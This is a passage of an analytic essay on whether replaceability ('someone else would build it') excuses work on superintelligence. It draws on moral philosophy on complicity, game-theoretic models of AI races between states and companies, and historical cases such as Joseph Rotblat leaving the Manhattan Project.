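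Glover thinks side effects are a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, whereas the person who takes the job instead might not have looked for any. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Somebody who takes the job intending to do as little as possible has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread beyond work. Self-disgust can also wear down the self-respect people need to behave well. Sometimes one refusal encourages others, which encourage still more, an effect Glover calls a spiral.

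These effects do not always decide the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might have little reason not to take part, and George fits that description quite well.

Anyone who wants George to refuse even then needs a different kind of reason. Glover considers a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He adds that we can admire a person's honesty or horror of killing and still think it led to the wrong decision.

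His complaint depends on how the replacement would behave. If the replacement would do exactly the same harm, George's refusal makes no one else worse off. The complaint applies only if the replacement would do more harm, or if George could do real good by taking the job. So someone who works on a superintelligence project because a rival would build the same thing cannot accuse those who refuse of sacrificing others.

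### MacAskill's defence of controversial work

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argues that being replaceable can be a positive reason to take a job, not just an excuse for taking it. He asks which careers an altruist has most reason to choose, leaving aside what anyone is obliged to do. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week, and the next candidate would have saved nine, the doctor saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. A banker who gives away two thirds of a large salary may do more good, because the next banker would probably have kept the money.

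MacAskill extends this to jobs that many people consider wrong, such as working for arms companies. He argues that it is often better to take such a job and donate the pay than to earn less in a harmless one. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp.

MacAskill's argument about harm starts with an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she turned the job down, someone else would produce at least as much carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide affects everyone wherever it comes from, so her taking the job leaves nobody worse off, and her donations help some of the poorest people. He thinks that well-informed victims of climate change would ask her to accept, much as the villagers begged Jim.

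A wheat speculator is a harder case, because she may hurt different people than her replacement would have. MacAskill says the job can still be the better choice if she does not intend the harm and either causes less of it than her replacement or brings about a much greater good. He compares this with bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used his earnings to save 1,200 Jews.

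Superintelligence is closer to the wheat case than to the carbon dioxide case, because a system in American hands would endanger different people from one in Chinese hands. A developer that builds it first therefore cannot claim that nobody is worse off. It would have to show that it will do less harm than the rival or that the benefits are much greater, and both claims depend on forecasts that a developer has an interest in making. Schindler's example gives little support either, because he deliberately ran his factories badly, unlike an engineer who does excellent work on a military system and gives away her salary.

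MacAskill accepts that integrity gives George a strong reason to refuse, but thinks few people are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep objection to oil companies or banks. Others object only because such work usually does damage, and he thinks they would be mistaken to avoid a job that served their deeper aim. Friedrich Engels hated working in a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill sees great integrity in that.

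This is a fair reply to Williams, but if integrity were the only objection to making nerve gas, a chemist who felt no qualms about it would have no reason to refuse. Most people would say that he has the same reason as George and fails to see it. That reason must have to do with the victims. It is usually called complicity, which means knowingly taking part in a wrong that someone else commits.

### What the excuse leaves out

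80,000 Hours, the careers charity of which MacAskill was president, later retreated from the argument. In a 2015 post, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Benjamin Todd apologises for the charity's early use of replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. His main point is that the argument shows only that a worker's real effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Even if the effect is half what it seems, a worker in a very harmful job can still do a great deal of harm.

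For practical reasons, a replacement probably will not cancel a worker's effect. Employers sometimes cannot find anyone suitable at the same salary, so the job stays empty. If they do find someone, that person may be much worse at the job than their first choice. 80,000 Hours also points out that the person who would have taken the job goes to work elsewhere.

Todd examines that last effect in his earlier thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). A worker who takes a job displaces another candidate, who takes a different job and displaces somebody else, and so on down a chain. The simple analysis omits this chain because it compares the worker with only one replacement. If George takes the post, the zealous chemist may work just as zealously at a different weapons laboratory, and George would then have moved the danger without reducing it. Similarly, an engineer who joins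 a careful AI company to keep out a reckless engineer may send that engineer to a competitor. Todd argues that the consequences usually do settle which job is better, once people trace the whole chain.

80,000 Hours notes that under most moral theories other than consequentialism (the view that only results decide what is right), it is wrong to harm someone directly even if the harm would happen anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman would shoot him moments later.

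The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *If you want to do the most good* objects that the excuse of being replaceable "has no moral limit to what it can justify". MacAskill says that morally sensitive people could not bring themselves to take reprehensible jobs, but the post replies that people who do terrible things usually think well of themselves. In the comments, Richard Yetter Chappell suggests drawing a clearer line at acts that violate somebody's rights, so that replaceability can still count when a job contributes to harm only indirectly. The post's author answers with the example of ten hitmen who each give the same victim a tenth of a fatal dose. All ten have taken part in a murder, even though no single dose would have killed him.

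Many superintelligence projects would count as indirect under Chappell's distinction, since a general or a police chief would have to give the harmful order. The example of the ten hitmen shows that indirectness does not excuse everyone, but the hitmen share a plan to kill, which most AI engineers do not. The engineers' responsibility seems to depend on how much they know about the customer's plans and how closely their work serves them.

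Everyone can also use this excuse at once. Suppose only two companies can build a dangerous system, and each says truthfully that the other would build it. If both accept the excuse, the system gets built and neither company made a difference by itself, yet it would not exist if both refused. The excuse would clear everyone who caused the disaster, so it cannot be a full account of responsibility. But Glover's example of the disarming state still applies. The companies' shared responsibility doesn't show that either would make the world safer by withdrawing alone.

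### Forge's case against weapons research

John Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) states the complicity objection as a "means principle", under which it is wrong to knowingly equip others to do harm unless that harm is justified. The purpose of a weapons researcher's work is to enable others to do harm, even if she never hurts anyone herself.

Forge thinks such work is hard to justify because research produces designs, and a design lasts much longer than the emergency that prompted it. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle for the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and was distressed in old age that people were using it to kill civilians. Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. By the time the project had worked out how to detonate a plutonium bomb, it was clear that Germany had no such programme, but the work continued.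 The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but few other scientists did. The hydrogen bombs in the world's arsenals now use the project's detonation method.

In Forge's view, working only on defence does not solve the problem, because no weapon is inherently defensive. An aggressor also needs protection from the country it attacks. Someone using a guided bomb can use its accuracy to avoid a hospital or to hit it.

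Forge argues in his later work that people should not do weapons research at all, although he says in *The Morality of weapons research* that his account is not absolutist. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he explains that creating a new means of harm is justified only when its creators can reasonably expect it to prevent at least as much harm as it causes. He distinguishes building weapons from designing them. Soviet factories were right to make T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, but later tanks of the same design helped to suppress the East German uprising of 1953.

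Jai Galliott replies in the same debate that withdrawing is not a reasonable response for people with the skill and money to make weapons better. A "less reputable manufacturer" may take over the work, and correcting the damage afterwards is expensive. Responsible makers could, for example, design a weapon that calls off a strike when it detects the Red Cross symbol. Galliott also worries that a broad ban would remove ways to reduce killing, as the ban on tear gas in war denies soldiers an alternative to bullets.

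His reply is partly persuasive, but he assumes that the customer wants the limits and that a responsible maker can keep them in place. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how weak contractual limits become once the customer holds the model. His reply also gives every maker a reason to count itself among the responsible ones.

A better objection to Forge's argument about the future is that a designer who must worry about unjust wars in fifty years should also count the just wars and successful deterrence that her design may make possible. Nobody can forecast either, and it isn't clear why ignorance should always count against the work, unless the harm could not be undone.

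Forge holds designers responsible mainly for an invention's primary purpose, the thing they design it to do, and a superintelligence designed for science and business is not primarily a weapon. His argument clearly applies to an engineer who adapts the system to choose targets. Whether it applies to the rest of the project depends largely on what "knowingly" means. Leaders who accept that grave misuse is a serious possibility, and that they could not prevent it, can hardly say that they did not know. His point about designs also fits AI especially well, because an army can copy the file that contains a trained model in hours, whereas it needs factories to copy a tank.

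### An engineer, a company and a state

The excuse that someone else would do the work is usually most plausible for an engineer. A large AI company receives many applications, so losing one competent programmer barely slows it down. But a few researchers are much better than anyone the company could hire instead. The excuse is therefore weakest for the people whose work contributes most to the danger.

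Engineers also tend to have other good offers, unlike George, so they give up less by refusing. Leaving achieves little if they join a competitor's superintelligence project, but it may achieve more if they go into medical research. Those who stay can still protest, as employees of OpenAI and Google did when they supported Anthropic in court. The kind of work also matters, since someone who tests whether a model gives accurate medical advice is much further from military misuse than someone who adapts it for a surveillance system.

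A leading American company could be replaced within weeks or months in the present market, but its position differs from an engineer's because it raises the money, buys the chips and creates the jobs. It therefore cannot blame the work's existence on how easily its employees can be replaced. Its decisions also get far more attention. Williams thought that George's choice would set no precedent because George was not a public figure, but a chief executive who closes a project and explains why could set one. A company that stays because it is more careful than its rivals should be able to name a harmful sale that it will refuse and they will make.

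A state is the hardest of the three to replace. A foreign rival might build superintelligence if the state didn't, but nobody else would commit the acts that the state's own army and police commit. A government that uses the system to crush its opponents can't excuse itself by saying that a foreign dictator would have done so. It also can't argue that one domestic company would replace another, because it could pass a law to stop them all.

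States, unlike companies, have a duty to protect their citizens from attack. Forge allows weapons research when there is an immediate threat of aggression. He proposes that researchers keep the patents, license them to the state until the danger passes, and then have the remaining weapons destroyed, though he concedes that this may be utopian. It would be even harder with AI, because no inspector could be certain that every copy of a model was gone. A government facing a real threat therefore has a better justification than any company for building the system, but that justification covers only using it for defence.

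### What each side should conclude

A consequentialist should treat replaceability as a matter of degree. Suppose an engineer's work would add ten units of expected harm, and the company has an 80 per cent chance of finding a replacement, who would add nine. Refusing the job would prevent 10 − 0.8 × 9 = 2.8 units. If the replacement were reckless and would add fifteen, refusing would increase expected harm by 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 units. These invented figures show that replaceability alone doesn't settle the choice. The engineer must also consider the good she could do in each job, the effect on her colleagues, and where the other candidate would work if she took the job.

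The risk of misuse seems to differ little between American companies, so these other effects will often decide whether an engineer should take part. An engineer who could do useful work elsewhere will often have reason to do so. If a company's replacements would be nearly as quick and no safer, a consequentialist has no strong reason to demand that it abandon the project. But the two choices are then about equally harmful, so "someone else would do it" doesn't justify continuing either, and the company still needs a positive reason to build the system.

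A non-consequentialist should say that replaceability does not excuse direct participation in aggression, unlawful killing or repression. An engineer should refuse to build a tool for tracking down dissidents even if ten colleagues would build it instead. General research is a less clear case, because the developer intends no harm and the customer may never cause any. Complicity becomes harder to deny as misuse becomes more likely and as the developer could foresee more of it.

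Complicity can therefore be a reason to abandon the project even if the third premise is false. A developer convinced that its government will use the system for conquest has a reason to stop, whether or not stopping would make the world safer. That reason can be outweighed, as it is for Jim, when refusing would lead to something far worse and the people in danger would want the developer to continue. A developer that is only guessing at a rival's intentions cannot claim this exception. Selling the project to a competitor would not avoid complicity either, because the developer would still have supplied the means.

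## How one project's choice changes what its rivals do

Rivals watch each other, so a project's decision to continue or stop can change what they do. If it continues, it may frighten a foreign government into starting its own programme or push a competitor to skip safety tests. If it stops, it may calm those rivals or convince one of them that it can now win. The claim that someone else would build superintelligence anyway leaves out these reactions.

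### Adding the rivals' reactions to the sum

In the earlier illustration, a project with a 0.30 chance of finishing first and a misuse risk of 0.10 faced rivals with a 0.60 chance and a misuse risk of 0.25. The total risk was 0.18 if the project continued and 0.2175 if it stopped and rivals mostly took its place. But the project's presence could make its rivals more dangerous, perhaps because they drop limits on military use to win government money. If their misuse risk rises from 0.25 to 0.32 as a result, the risk of continuing becomes 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.222, and stopping is slightly safer. The two choices are equally risky when the rivals' misuse risk is 0.3125, a quarter higher than the original 0.25.

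A project's withdrawal could also make its rivals more dangerous. When rivals mostly failed to replace the project, stopping lowered the risk to 0.1725. But suppose the withdrawal tempted an aggressive government to join the rivals, raising their average misuse risk from 0.25 to 0.27. The risk after stopping would then be 0.69 × 0.27 = 0.186, which is higher than the risk of continuing. All these figures are invented. Small changes in the rivals' behaviour can change whether stopping is safer than continuing, because the rivals account for most of the risk.

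Nobody has measured how rivals react to one project's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to provoke more racing, because a state that sees another racing may decide that it must race too or be dominated. It may also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2025 that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants the technology, but we can't infer from it whether Alibaba would speed up or slow down if an American competitor dropped out.

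### Why more teams take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model a race between teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

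Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team finds losing as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams therefore means less safety. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning but adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, and there are fewer of those cases when it has more competitors.

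Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *e* is 1 and µ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes large risks. Real AI companies publish test scores and release models within weeks of each other, so they are closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

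Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

In the left-hand column, the risk falls from 60 to 50 per cent if one of five teams leaves. This gives some support to abandonment, but the teams in the model differ only in capability, so it cannot represent the fear that the most careful team would be the one to leave. The model also assumes that some team always builds the AI. The disaster it describes is an accident caused by neglecting safety, whereas an army can misuse a system that works perfectly.

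### When holding back pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar methods to two states, aiming to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it was released in May, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. But the appendix sets out all the mathematics, so readers can check it.

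Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state runs no such risk but works more slowly. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control is *C* times as bad as a safe victory is good. The greater the uncertainty about the technology, σ, the less the result depends on who is ahead.

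Suppose two equal states are in a contest where the winner gets everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. When the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.50. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57 if *C* is 1, but only 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.45 if *C* is 2. Racing is therefore the better response to a rival's pause only when *C* is below about 1.6.

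If the rival races, pausing pays only when *C* reaches about 8.9. A state that pauses alone cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. The appendix's formulas give these values of *C* above which pausing pays:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.59 | 8.86 |
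| A leader that is 0.2 ahead | any value | 1.35 |
| A follower that is 0.2 behind | 3.56 | 16.4 |

A lead of 0.2 is large in this model. The leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states behave alike, and still has a 62 per cent chance if it pauses while the follower races. A leader therefore gives up much less by being cautious than one of two equal states would.

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to describe four "strategic worlds". In the first, Preemption, both states race because neither fears loss of control enough to stop. Two equal states are in this world when *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race otherwise. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause.

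The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, this happens when *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56. The pause triples the follower's chance of winning, from 12 to 38 per cent, which tempts the follower to race. The leader still prefers to pause, because pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to less than 6.

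The thresholds change a great deal with the assumptions. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two figures for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then raises the chance of winning by less. Reducing *W* to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing is then less bad, which makes it easier for states to be careful.

In practice, governments' choices depend on how large they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite scientists' warnings, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Much of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has since announced "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he believes *W* is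 high rather than *C*. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

### What the thresholds leave out

In this model, pausing means working more slowly and safely. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and takes the prize. But a state that abandoned its project would have no chance of winning. If its rival raced on, the risk of losing control would still be 15 per cent, because the rival would be certain to finish. Under the model, a state would therefore never gain by abandoning its project alone, however large *C* was. That result depends on the assumption that somebody always succeeds. If the rival could finish only by copying the leader's work, abandonment by the leader might prevent the catastrophe altogether.

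*C* also measures loss of control and leaves out misuse. Both states suffer if a superintelligence escapes control, so that fear gives both a reason to pause. Misuse mostly harms others, and the government responsible may even consider it a success. Fear of what a rival would do if it won belongs in *W*, and a higher *W* raises every positive threshold in the table, which gives each state more reason to race.

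A pause can even raise the risk of misuse while lowering the risk of losing control. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and, as in the earlier illustration, its misuse risk is 10 per cent and the follower's is 25 per cent. If both race, the combined risk of misuse is about 12 per cent. If only the leader pauses, that risk rises to about 16 per cent, because the follower is more likely to win, but the risk of losing control falls by more than half.

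The risk of misuse could still encourage cooperation if governments also feared misuse by their own side. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, and finds that such accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. A ruler who worried that his own generals might use a superintelligence to overthrow him would have a reason to want a slower race, but one who planned to use it against his own opponents would not.

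### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

People who think a race is inevitable often compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, which *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces to RAND's work in the 1950s. Two captured criminals must each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, though both would be better off staying silent. If the race to superintelligence works this way, a promise to hold back is worthless because each state gains by breaking it.

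According to Roussel and colleagues, the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the prisoner's dilemma with the rival view that the problem is one of trust. It includes states' beliefs about costs and timing, and the returns they earn before anyone reaches AGI. These returns matter because a state or company that profits from each improved AI system has a reason to keep going even if it doubts that AGI itself is worth having.

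Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a "trust dilemma". In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so verification of an agreement would not have to be perfect.

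But the one-in-nine figure depends on how highly each state values mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would hold back only if it thought the other at least as likely to hold back as to race. Katzke and Futerman also show how restraint can fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build the system. The two outcomes might not be equally bad for humanity as a whole.

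Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn one game into the other step by step. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate anyone. Racing and restraint are now equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races.

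Only their last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, turns the race into a problem of trust. They justify this change by the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the order of the steps shows that the danger of a race does not by itself make restraint rational for a state acting alone. The state must also expect enough benefit from cooperation to prefer it to winning.

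Both papers assume that states mainly want to survive. Katzke and Futerman say they make this assumption because advocates of racing also make it when they present the American effort as self-defence. A government that wanted to conquer its neighbours might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, however much the other side trusted it. This is an important limitation because the argument about military misuse concerns exactly such governments.

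### Defeat and loss of control

A state that provokes its rivals into a race might lose it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, but think it may feel compelled to start if the United States keeps insisting that a race is under way. This danger is greatest for a leader whose rivals have the money and chips to catch up but have so far chosen other priorities.

Racing also makes it harder to control what the racers build. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next. Safety tests also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. Advocates of racing reply that researchers need powerful systems in order to learn how to control them, and that those systems can help with the research. That may well be true, but it is a reason to reach each level of ability and then pause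 there for a while, which a racing state cannot easily do.

Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive military advantage would require a rapid leap in ability, which would leave the winner very little time to develop new controls. Someone who expects slow improvement has less reason to fear losing control, but also less reason to race.

Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that governments could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project. Discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. How much risk a state should take to avoid defeat depends largely on which view is right.

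### Preventive attack

A rival that expects to lose the race may attack before the leader can finish. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project can avoid a serious risk of attack in only a few situations. One is that its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the project would not need to beat them. Another is that the project is secret, but its data centres, electricity use and staff movements would be hard to hide. The last is that its rivals believe they could still win, in which case the race is so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

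The attack could be limited to data centres and chip factories, without nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They also think developers' statements could alarm other governments. Dario Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and officials in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably take that as a threat.

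Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about strikes on a rival's programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to attack. A strike might fail to destroy the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless computer research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think an attack would become more likely if a rival could see AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

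War could also result from a misjudgment. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but current tests measure an AI system's abilities poorly. Two states might therefore both expect to win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its networks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States would sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence, so nobody would try to build one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but point out that bombing data centres cannot stop progress in methods or chips. If developers learned to keep saboteurs out, missile strikes might become the only threat left. A government could then strike a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was inside.

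An American company that stopped alone would do little to prevent such an attack. A Chinese planner would care whether the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, and would still see the other American projects. If a state closed its only project and could show that it had, it would remove the target. A country whose leading project is far ahead of its domestic competitors falls between these cases. Closing that project could delay the point at which a rival felt it had to attack or be defeated.

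### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in 2024, when he wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. He feared that an authoritarian state could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. He wanted the United States to give up part of its lead to work on safety, and to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

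The models support part of this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that everyone knows to be far ahead can be safe and still win the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.2 lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.86 to 1.35. A government that worries about loss of control should therefore welcome a large lead by the most cautious state.

Hunter Ash, a more recent defender of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that superintelligence lacks the balance that nuclear weapons created, because a state that has lost the race cannot build its own system in time to retaliate. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a treaty. "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," he writes. If he is right, a state that wrongly trusts its rival cannot recover from the mistake.

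A different argument for speed is that the period of uncertainty before AGI is itself dangerous. Perry World House, in its collection on the AGI race, asks whether the greatest risks come from that period or from the race. "Racing toward clarity", Sarah Kreps's chapter in the collection, proposes in its subtitle that accelerating development could improve strategic stability. Faster progress might shorten the time in which governments guess at each other's abilities, but it would also give them less time to correct a wrong guess.

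The greatest weakness of Aschenbrenner's plan is that the United States must first obtain the large lead. Both models take the competitors' capabilities as given, so they leave out the risks a state would run to pull ahead. The best open AI models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the temptation to race is strongest when states are nearly level. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan requires China to refrain from a preventive war while the United States pulls ahead, and then either to accept American terms or to lose its government with tolerable harm to everyone else.

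Ash's argument is sound if the winner takes all. Large nuclear arsenals make that doubtful, though a small country without nuclear weapons could still lose everything. The argument is also more persuasive the more certain the rival is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its opponent will race regardless. Much of the danger would then exist whether or not the state joined in, and joining would at least reduce the chance that the opponent dominated everyone. They think such certainty is unrealistic, but a state could be nearly certain if a hostile government had a crash programme that it refused to discuss.

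States also have choices besides winning the race and restricting it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving the arrival of advanced AI, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter enemies' AI-enabled weapons. This would make losing the race less disastrous, lowering *W* in Roussel and colleagues' terms, and so would make holding back easier.

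Even if America should stay ahead of China, a company that appeals to the national interest has to show that the country's lead depends on that company's work. It couldn't easily show this if several American companies were equally advanced, but it might if its domestic competitors were a year behind.

### Stopping for good or on conditions

Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could build trust through conditional commitments, in which one side promises to hold back as long as the other does. This gives the other side a reason to hold back, because the first side could start again. A paused project can still make that threat, but one that has dismissed its staff and sold its chips cannot, so its rivals have nothing to lose by racing on. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence within hours. One exchange between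 two companies is weak evidence, and a proposal is easy to make, but nobody announced that they would speed up to take advantage.

Abandonment could still influence a government that started its programme only because it feared an American superintelligence, since the end of the American effort would remove its reason to race. A conditional pause might not reassure that government, because the Americans could resume in secret. A government that wanted superintelligence for conquest would welcome either a pause or abandonment. A commercial rival would mostly see a chance to attract customers and engineers.

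A project's leaders would therefore need to know why its rivals are racing to predict the effect of abandoning it. If the project is one of several evenly matched American companies, the effect is probably small, since the others would still be racing each other. In the illustration, stopping became safer only once the project's presence made its rivals a quarter more dangerous, and one company among equals seems unlikely to have that much influence. A project far ahead of everyone else might, because its rivals would be reacting mainly to it. But it would also have the most time to spare for safety work, so its leaders could slow down more easily than anyone else and might not need to abandon it.

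## What followed when people or states withdrew from weapons work

Models of a race rest on guesses about how rivals would react, but scientists, companies and governments have withdrawn from weapons work before, which provides some historical evidence. Four cases are especially useful: a physicist who left the atomic bomb project, a state that gave up biological weapons, thousands of academics who refused money for missile defence, and a company that let a drone contract lapse. Only the state ended a whole programme. The others withdrew their labour from projects that somebody else controlled, so their cases are better evidence about refusing to take part than about abandoning a project.

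All four cases are famous, which may make withdrawal look less effective than it is. Historians would have little to write about a weapon that never existed because the people who could have invented it declined to try. The cases therefore show what can happen after someone leaves, but not how often that person is replaced.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to forget the idea because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he feared German physicists would have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland, he decided Britain needed a bomb so that it could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. He began experiments in Liverpool and in early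 1944 joined the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

By then his fear was out of date. In June 1942 Arthur Compton had warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs the following year. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this conclusion while any real doubt remained. He was asking spies to prove that something did not exist, which they can rarely do. Allied investigators confirmed the British conclusion only in November 1944, after searching German laboratories and papers.

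Rotblat could also judge the German threat from what he saw at Los Alamos. The Americans were still far from a bomb despite an immense effort and intact industry, so Germany was unlikely to have one before it lost the war. He kept working for most of the year in case the Germans had found a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, a museum's excerpt from his 1985 essay, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat was shocked, but he later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news about Germany. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

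The project tested a bomb seven months after Rotblat left, with no sign that his absence had delayed it. He seems to have been the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for this reason, although Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that a few leading physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to join the project at all. Colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany most often told Rotblat that they stayed out of curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, while others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. By late 1944, the project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb that had started it.

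Rotblat's departure had little chance of persuading anyone else, because security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. They had accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and they imposed the ban even though they conceded that their file was worthless. According to The New York Review of Books, they threatened to arrest him if he broke it. He said instead that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Glover hopes that one refusal will encourage others, but the others have to hear about it, and Rotblat first gave his reasons in public forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

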